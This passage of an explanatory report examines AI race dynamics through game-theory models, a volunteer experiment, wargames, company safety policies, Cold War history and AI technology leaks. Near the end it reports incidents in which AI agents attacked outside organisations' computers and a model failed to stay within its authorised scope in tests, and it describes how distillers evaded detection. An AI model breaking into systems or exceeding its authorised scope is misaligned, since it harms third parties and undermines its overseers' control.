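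Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In each round the countries earn something from ordinary progress, and AGI has some chance of arriving. Restraint is easier when that chance is low, because a rival then has many rounds in which to punish a country that breaks an understanding. In the example with a cost of 2, a country gains a net 1 from accelerating at the moment AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round and countries can't react to each other, they will hold back only if the careful pace earns about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it must earn 1 more. That condition is hard to meet, since companies usually hurry because new products bring in money sooner. It is more plausible if countries can punish each other. When AGI is far enough away, the careful pace then only has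 to earn more when both countries adopt it than the fast pace does when both accelerate, but the threat of punishment weakens as AGI gets closer.

### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

In both games above, a bad enough disaster can make restraint stable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first released in December 2025) concludes instead that a larger disaster does nothing to slow the race.

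In Tan's model, two states are ready or nearly ready to deploy AGI, and deployment has a cost, I. If the AI is safe, which has probability π, the state that deployed first takes nearly all of a prize V. Otherwise both states suffer a disaster of size D. If the winner takes everything, the leader's payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

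Suppose that deploying costs 1, the prize is 10, and the AI has a 50% chance of being safe. If a disaster harms each state by 20, the leader can expect −6 and the follower −10. If it harms each by 200, they can expect −96 and −100. Leading is better by 4 in both cases, so each state deploys, although both would be better off if neither did. Tan calls these conditions the "suicide region". A state in a race deploys as soon as the prize is worth more than 2. With a disaster of 20, a state without a rival would wait until the prize was worth more than 22, and a planner who cared about both states would wait until it was worth more than 42. With a disaster of 200, those two thresholds rise to 202 and 402, but the threshold for a state in a race stays at 2. A worse disaster therefore makes the suicide region larger.

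The disaster cancels out because of an assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy at the same moment an AI that is just as likely to cause a disaster. Arden then can't reduce the danger by waiting, so it has no reason to take the danger into account. Sharing the disaster isn't enough to cancel it out, since both sides also share it in the assurance game, where its size matters a great deal. The assumption amounts to setting p, the chance that Boral waits, to zero in that game. In the nuclear standoff that Tan uses as a contrast, a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes it less willing to strike first.

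Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues describe the time before a race starts, while his own model starts with the race under way and assumes the rival is rushing. He also leaves a full calculation of the value of waiting to future research. His result is therefore most convincing for the last weeks before deployment, if both states are ready and neither can see what the other is doing. It's much less convincing for the years before that, when each side can still influence what the other expects. Tan also argues that a smaller accident wouldn't slow the race, because the prize would be as large as before. But an accident that frightened both governments might make each less certain that the other would go ahead, and then the size of the disaster would matter again.

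In Tan's model, fear of disaster can become a reason to hurry. Suppose Arden believes that its own AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and that Boral's has only a 40 percent chance. Leading then has an extra benefit of 0.1 × D, where D is the harm from a disaster, because a victory for Arden would make a disaster less likely. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium". It is 2 if D is 20, and 20 if D is 200. If Boral also believes that its own AI is the safer one, both will hurry and at least one of them will be wrong. Tan mentions Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as leaders who have defended their part in the race in roughly this way. A developer that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to slow down, but few developers say that about their rivals.

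Tan considers two remedies. A regulator could require developers to post a deposit and forfeit it if they deploy an uncertified system. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice D, which Tan admits is impossible if D is the cost of global ruin. It's also unclear who could collect it from a great power. Alternatively, the competitors could agree to share the prize. In the example with a disaster of 20, the follower would need to receive about 48 percent of the prize.

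The cancellation also fails if a second racer adds to the danger. In the game with a prize of 10, Arden gains 5 by racing when Boral is already racing. If two hasty projects are more dangerous than one, and the extra expected loss is more than 5, Arden should wait even if Boral is certain to race. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, adds accumulating risks to a series of games about AGI and concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

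### Laggards who gamble, and safety research that backfires

Real competitors learn as they go, and a state that is behind can catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models this. Two states climb through three levels of knowledge about a dangerous technology, each with some chance of advancing in every period. At the third level, a state can use the technology safely and win. Before that, it can wait or deploy what it has. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win but also to cause a disaster. At the second level, it can choose a simpler version it understands better. A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which is again the enmity and is always less than 1.

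Suppose both states are at the second level. If they wait until one of them masters the technology, there will be no disaster and each has an even chance of losing, so the expected harm to each is e/2. If one deploys the simpler version now, it has a chance r of ending the race at once, which includes a small chance δ of ending it with a disaster. Deploying removes a share r of the expected harm from losing and adds an expected harm of δ from disaster. The state therefore deploys if r × e/2 is greater than δ. If r is 0.2 and δ is 0.01, it waits only if the enmity e is 0.1 or less.

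The laggard's behaviour also depends on enmity. It can't build the simpler version safely, because that version is the most advanced it can make. If the enmity is moderate, or its technology has little chance of winning, it waits until it has caught up, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap. If the enmity is high and its technology might work, it takes the risk while still behind. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can build something equally powerful with less risk. Stafford and colleagues give the example of a new American weapon. Britain would be unlikely to take risks to catch up, but Russia might.

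This is very different from Armstrong and colleagues' rule that a smaller lead always means less safety. The laggard in their model never learns anything, so catching up can't make it more careful. They also leave out the possibility that everyone waits for a safe version. Game theory alone therefore can't support a claim that narrow leads are always dangerous or always safe.

Stafford and colleagues also found that, in their model, safety research can raise the total risk. They took an enmity of 0.3 and a laggard one level behind, and calculated what happens as the most powerful version becomes safer. If each attempt to use that version has a 21 percent chance of causing a disaster, neither state deploys anything until the laggard catches up, and then both use the simpler version. If researchers reduce that chance to 16 percent, both states deploy the most powerful version they have at every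 stage, and the total risk is higher. This resembles what researchers call risk compensation, as when drivers go faster because they have better brakes. Stafford and colleagues suggest that the same could happen with fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have held back from using partly because they fear terrible mistakes.

Once a technology is safe enough that both states would use it anyway, however, every further safety improvement reduces the risk. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner because they are already reckless. Reducing enmity, unlike improving safety, never raises the risk in this model. These are best-case results, because where several equilibria exist, Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one, and real governments may not reach it.

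### Does it help to know how far ahead a rival is?

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, re-examined the finding that knowledge is dangerous. They object to the assumptions in Armstrong and colleagues' model that a team with even the slightest advantage is certain to win and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

In their own model, better performance improves a team's odds without guaranteeing victory. They call the strength of this effect decisiveness, meaning how reliably the better team wins, not how much power the winner gains. In a standard formula of this type, a team with a small advantage of 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and more than 99 percent of the time if it is 50. Armstrong and colleagues in effect made decisiveness infinite, so the better team always wins.

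When competitors learn one another's capabilities, they compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead if they find they are close. If decisiveness is very high, the second effect is stronger, and public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. If decisiveness is moderate, openness makes the race safer. Cutting corners then only slightly improves the chance of winning, so competitors who know where they stand spend more on safety unless they are nearly level, while those who don't know keep taking risks. More decisive races are also at least as dangerous as less decisive ones for most of the values that Emery and colleagues tried.

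Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the AI race. It would be very high if an intelligence explosion allowed a team with a two-week lead to pull away for good. It would be much lower if luck, chip supplies and skill in using AI all affect who wins, and governments would then have less reason to hide their progress.

Tan argues that the effect of openness also depends on timing. Early in a race, inspectors could show the leader that its rival is years away from AGI, which would let the leader finish its safety work. Late in the race, inspections could show that the leader is about to deploy, and the laggard might then rush out an unsafe system as a last resort, unless the sides had already agreed to share the benefits of AGI.

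Emery and colleagues also allow the loser's AI to cause a disaster. In their model, the race becomes more dangerous the more the overall danger depends on the loser. Losers tend to be weaker teams that have taken fewer precautions, and every team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions, as countries rely on others to cut carbon emissions. The competitors can't stay out of the race. They only choose how careful to be, and each gets just part of the benefit of its own care. A second dangerous project can still give a state a reason to wait, as described earlier, if the state can stay out altogether and so remove one source of danger.

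### What the models leave out

In these models, a state that is losing the race can cut safety, wait or accept defeat, but it can't bomb a data centre or sabotage a training run. A leader that expected an attack might hurry to finish before it came, or it might slow down to reassure its rival. The models also leave out theft. Under the rule of Armstrong and colleagues, a thief who copied the leader's technology would erase the leader's lead and, with it, any room for safety precautions. But a thief might also copy the leader's safety methods, and no one has a good estimate of which effect would be larger.

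In the models, competitors also have more reliable information than real governments do. Even teams that don't know one another's capabilities know the odds of disaster and the value of the prize. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of it are often inaccurate. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already got into its systems. Two states could then each believe they were ahead, which can't happen when everyone knows everyone's capability.

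Treating a country as a single player also leaves out conflicts within it. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their companies go. In practice, a chief executive might gain a fortune from a successful launch and suffer only a tiny part of the harm from a disaster, which would make the company more reckless than its government. A company's engineers can also resign or refuse to take part, which no player in these games can do.

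Safety and speed may not always conflict. Abraham and colleagues mention that hasty development could cause small accidents, which might turn the public against AI and slow the hasty country. If precautions sometimes help a team win, the pressure to cut them is weaker than all of these models suggest.

Finally, people sometimes keep racing after their rival drops out, whereas a competitor in a model slows down. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. His calculations were flawed, but some physicists kept worrying until the first test in July 1945. Stafford and colleagues attribute such risk-taking partly to fear of a German bomb, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

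## Do people, companies and governments take more risk when they fear falling behind?

In game theory, competitors calculate their interests correctly, but real people may be more timid or more reckless. Researchers have directly tested behaviour in an AI race only on volunteers playing for a few pounds. The evidence on companies and governments comes from written policies and the historical record, where fear of a rival is mixed with other motives.

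### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever had gone further won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a little each round, and more if they chose Unsafe.

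A player who chose Unsafe in any round and then won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

These rules reward a player for being slightly less careful than the rival, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose the maximum risk of a setback is 90 percent, the game lasts nine rounds (the expected length) and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins outright, with a 10 percent risk of a setback, and can expect to earn about 99. But the rival can reason the same way, and if both always choose Unsafe,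 they can expect to earn only about 7 each. The table shows the expected earnings and how often players chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Each earns if both always choose Safe | Each earns if both always choose Unsafe | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

In the 10 percent group, two players who both choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who both choose Safe, so choosing Unsafe was hardly reckless. In the 90 percent group, players stood to lose a lot by choosing Unsafe. A winner who chose it 56 percent of the time had about an even chance of losing everything.

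Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions before they collected data, and both failed. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no difference. They also expected players' choices to depend on their general attitude to risk, which they measured by having each player pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The gamble players picked did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

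The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe more often than people in the other groups, but the difference was only just statistically significant. The groups also differed in ways other than maximum risk. South Africans made up 69 percent of this group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group, and the researchers ran the groups at different times. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer significant once they controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

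### How players reacted to their rivals

After these failures, Fernández Domingos and Han searched 2,888 decisions by 338 players for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position in the race, a rival's Unsafe choice in one round multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe in the next by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.61). That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

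The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But this was statistically significant only when the researchers accounted for the player's first-round choice. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were no more careful when they were ahead. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, perhaps because Unsafe choices had put them ahead.

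Fernández Domingos and Han also built a computer simulation in which players copy successful strategies. Always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was low, while starting with Safe and then copying the rival did best when it was high. But the simulation matched the real players most closely when success had very little influence on which strategies spread, so it adds little evidence that people were responding sensibly to the race.

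A bigger problem is that everyone in the experiment had a rival. To find out whether competition itself makes people take risks, researchers would need to compare these players with others who faced the same choices alone. Earlier contest experiments help a little. Fernández Domingos and Han cite studies in which people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took nearly everything, although details such as the rules and the players' earlier results also mattered.

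Setbacks in the experiment also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in a real AI race could kill people who had no part in it. That might make a developer more careful, because it would feel responsible for them, or less careful, because it would suffer only a small part of the harm. And a volunteer who risks £2 has no colleagues who might object and no board or voters to answer to. The experiment therefore supports the modest conclusion that some people take more risk when a rival does, but it is much weaker evidence of how a state would behave.

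### Officials in simulated crises

Simulation games come closer to the decisions of governments. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers began developing in 2018, teams play governments and technology companies in a race to advanced AI. After reviewing 43 games, facilitators reported that races tended to destabilise the simulated world and that teams usually had to cooperate to avoid catastrophe. But facilitators also decide what happens after a risky move, so the results partly reflect their beliefs about AI.

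RAND has run a larger series of exercises with policymakers, researchers and people from industry. According to Girven, it ran 52 exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours. Each exercise takes two hours, so the average was about 13 players per exercise.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which players advise the US president. They first learn from American intelligence agencies that China has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to build AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

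Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Players who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Those who thought the first country with AGI would keep its advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that might make a crisis between the two countries more dangerous.

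This fits the idea that fear of falling behind leads people to accept risk, but it doesn't show that the fear caused their choices, because nobody randomly gave some players a frightening report and others a reassuring one. People who already distrusted China may have been both more afraid of losing and keener to race. Such weaknesses are common in wargames. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reviewed wargames and found that most of those claiming to be analytical lacked adequate controls or tests of statistical significance, and that small numbers of runs were normal.

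Written scenarios, even plausible ones, are weaker evidence still, because their writers choose what the characters do. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses AI 2027, a detailed story about the next few years of AI, to illustrate how competition could erode safety and lead officials to consider bombing a rival's data centres.

### What specialists expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

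The experts rated the harm they expected from competition between developers or states at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only dangerous AI capabilities and the use of AI for weapons or cyberattacks scored as high. If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competition by 2030 at 16.6 percent on average. If they took practical, affordable precautions, the figure fell to about 7 percent. This drop of about ten percentage points was among the largest for any risk. The experts may think this danger is relatively easy to reduce, but the drop may also be large because the initial estimate was high.

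The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses or comparable damage to institutions, which is a much lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity. It described competition as increasing the risk of unsafe releases, so the experts estimated how much harm would follow, not whether competition raises that risk.

The panel is also not a neutral sample. Its members rated only risks in their own areas, some had volunteered, and specialists tend to give extreme events higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasting. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, competition wasn't among the five most common choices. Han, who co-wrote the race experiment, is also one of the study's many authors, so the two sources aren't completely independent. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take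 the danger seriously, but its exact probabilities are unreliable.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies leave better evidence of their reasoning because several have published rules for when they will hold back. Some of these rules explicitly depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic originally promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The October 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent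 protections.

Competition is the best explanation for this change, because Anthropic's policy makes pausing depend on the size of its lead. The policy resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a developer can be only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic may sincerely fear that a less careful company would overtake it. But the condition also protects its revenue, and Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant. When the leading companies are only months apart, the condition may rarely be met.

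OpenAI adopted a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that relaxing its rules won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

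These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a careless competitor. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a rival released a similar model with safeguards rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective, but it would have to argue that the drop added little danger. That argument is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from one chatbot, a second chatbot's refusal protects fewer people. The argument is much less convincing for loss of control, because a second system that escapes its makers' control is a new danger.

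The two policies show that two leading developers expected this pressure and allowed for it in advance, but they don't prove that either company has weakened a particular safeguard because of a rival. OpenAI's clause may not last, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules.

### Why companies held back in 2026

Leading AI developers sometimes stop important work despite competition. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's computers, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies then stopped some of their work that summer.

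OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered all other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

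The incidents most likely caused these pauses. The companies acted within weeks of discovering the incidents, and mostly stopped the kinds of work in which something had gone wrong. Anthropic's new policy did not require it to pause unless it had a significant lead, but it paused some work anyway. A written policy can therefore be a poor guide to what a company will do just after its own system has broken into someone else's.

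Liability could also have played a part. A company whose software attacks outsiders may face lawsuits and investigations, and it has customers and investors to reassure. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September, after the company's first pause. But according to Axios, the Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into the industry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Fear of another incident is hard to separate from fear of its legal consequences.

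Liability is more plausible as a reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Once OpenAI had these results, a release that went wrong would have been much harder to defend. But the results were also a good safety reason to wait, and OpenAI's earlier incidents had made the danger easier to believe.

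OpenAI held back its next model even though Anthropic had just moved ahead of it on an index of model performance from the firm Artificial Analysis, so fear of losing customers can't explain the decision. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched six days before the report, scored 58. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 53 earlier in the month.

Competition may still explain why the summer pauses were limited. Anthropic released another model on 1 September, and OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run. Similar problems had also slowed both companies at about the same time, so neither paused while its main rival continued at full speed. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would stop alone for a year. Dario Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down suggests that he didn't want to rely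 on companies acting alone.

### The missile gap

Governments have more at stake than companies, and often less reliable information about their rivals. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Many Americans came to believe their country was falling behind in long-range missiles. In February 1960, the US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. The air force, which stood to receive much of the money for new missiles and bombers, tended to give higher estimates than the army and navy. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign that year.

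The missile gap was in America's favour. In September 1961, using photographs from new spy satellites, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was probably about four.

Fear of the missile gap led the United States to take risks. The air force built bases for its Atlas missile while still testing the design, and the early missiles were unreliable. Four later exploded in their silos during fuelling exercises. In January 1960 General Thomas Power, who commanded the nuclear bombers, warned that about 300 Soviet missiles could virtually wipe out the American strike force in half an hour. His command began to keep some bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board, so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy them all on the ground. A year after his warning, one of these bombers broke up over North Carolina and dropped two bombs, one of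 which went through most of the steps needed to detonate.

But not everyone reacted the same way. A committee of experts told President Eisenhower in November 1957 that the country needed a huge increase in spending on missiles and fallout shelters. He sped up some missile programmes but rejected most of the plan. Secret flights by U-2 spy planes had found no sign of a large Soviet missile force, although they had covered only part of the country. Better information made Eisenhower less afraid, but he couldn't reassure the public without revealing the flights.

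Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no missile gap, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 McNamara said the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

The Soviet Union, which really was behind in long-range missiles, also gambled. In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for that weakness and partly to protect Cuba from invasion. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen said Kennedy later put the odds of the crisis leading to war at between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues argue that officials in an AI race might tolerate at least a 10 percent risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The Cuban crisis makes that easier to believe, although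 neither leader had agreed to such odds in advance.

A report of a secret Chinese AGI programme, like the one in RAND's exercise, could be as wrong as the missile estimates were and even harder to check.

### After Germany dropped out

The American atomic bomb project began largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted more proof. He had it by the end of April 1945, after Allied troops seized German uranium and captured some of the leading German scientists.

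Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed up the atomic bomb than between Germany's surrender in May 1945 and the bomb's use that August.

Officials had other reasons to continue the project. The United States was still at war with Japan, and a committee overseeing the project had discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943. Some officials also expected the bomb to give them more leverage over the Soviet Union. By then the project had cost nearly two billion dollars, and in March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the war economy, warned President Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if it failed. Fear of a rival had started the project, but these other reasons were enough to keep it going. Similarly, proof that China wasn't racing to superintelligence might not slow an American programme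 that already had money, staff and other uses.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project. He is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that the colleagues who stayed most often cited scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American effort because he feared a German bomb, stayed but changed his mind about using it. In July 1945, he and about seventy colleagues signed a petition, which President Truman probably never saw, against dropping the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender on published terms.

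## How does technology leak from one side to the other?

In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. AI can leak in more ways than the bomb could. A rival can steal a model's weights, learn a developer's methods from its employees, train its own model on a better model's answers, or get chips it isn't supposed to have.

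### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. The thief saves the cost of the training run, can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and can run copies of it to do AI research. But running many copies takes a lot of chips, and the weights don't show how the developer made them. A rival that stole a model in January would still have the same model in December unless it could improve the model itself or break in again.

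As of early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The closest confirmed cases are leaks by people who had legitimate access. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model, the company's chief executive acknowledged. Neither model was among the most capable of its time, and there is no sign a state was involved.

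The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and a state that stole a model could use it in secret. Companies may also keep quiet about breaches they discover. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology. OpenAI had told its staff, but not the public or the FBI.

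### Methods that leave with people

Algorithmic secrets are harder to guard than weights because researchers carry them in their heads. Much of this knowledge moves legally, when researchers change jobs. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, hired the senior Google researcher Wu Yonghui in early 2025 to lead its basic AI research, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist at the end of that year. Even recruits who take no documents bring experience. They know, for example, which expensive experiments failed, so their new employer needn't repeat them. They can't bring their old employer's computing power, data or colleagues.

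The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. From May 2022 to the spring of 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a private account. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors at his trial spoke of more than 500 files, while according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* a 2025 indictment put the number above 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but the case did not involve any model's weights.

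While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. In one document, Zhisuan claimed that it had experience with Google's platform and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also alleged that Ding had an intern use his Google identity card so he would appear to be in the office while he was promoting Zhisuan in China.

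In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions in August, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found too little evidence that Ding, while copying the files, knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to a government-backed programme for technical talent only later in 2023. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day short of twelve months in prison, because he considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient.

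Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The US government still treats the case as a matter of national security. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that in October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him. The trial established that an employee could copy Google's secrets for about a year, but not that Beijing sent him or that anyone built anything with the files. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) notes that his lawyers said there was no proof of commercial use, and that many Google employees and contractors could see the same documents. If the lawyers were right about access, the case makes Google's security look worse.

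A newer case involves a country outside the main contest. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in a conference room where executives discussed unpublished research and the company's dealings with governments. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with planting it. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that they later alleged a Saudi military official had bought tickets for his wife and son to leave the United States. Prosecutors have yet to prove these allegations, though the discovery of the recorder is less open to dispute.

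### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer can distill a rival's model without breaking into its systems, by questioning the model as an ordinary customer and training its own model on the answers. The most useful answers include the reasoning steps as well as the result.

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how well training a model on a stronger model's answers works. It took a medium-sized model that Alibaba had published and trained one copy by trial and error, and another on answers from its own much larger R1 model. The first copy solved 47 percent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, and the second, trained on only about 800,000 examples, solved about 73 percent.

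But distillation can't replace the rest of training. Lawfare reports that in February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each complained of distillation, and that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between its Claude models and Chinese laboratories, through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long (words or parts of words), the total would be 16 billion. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, roughly 900 times as many. A developer that relies on distillation still needs a good model of its own to start from, and chips to train it. That model learns only what the stronger one can already do, so the developer may struggle to take the lead.

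The US government took up the companies' complaint in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI and calls distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation, a weaker claim than saying it ordered it.

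Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Chinese companies allegedly avoided detection by buying access through grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations", spreading their requests over pools of premium accounts, and removing identifying details.

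The agencies also objected to the figure of $5.6 million that DeepSeek reportedly spent on training V3, because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. That is a fair criticism of how people have used the figure, but DeepSeek itself had said that it covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

China responded the next day. Its Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The Foreign Ministry called the accusations smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

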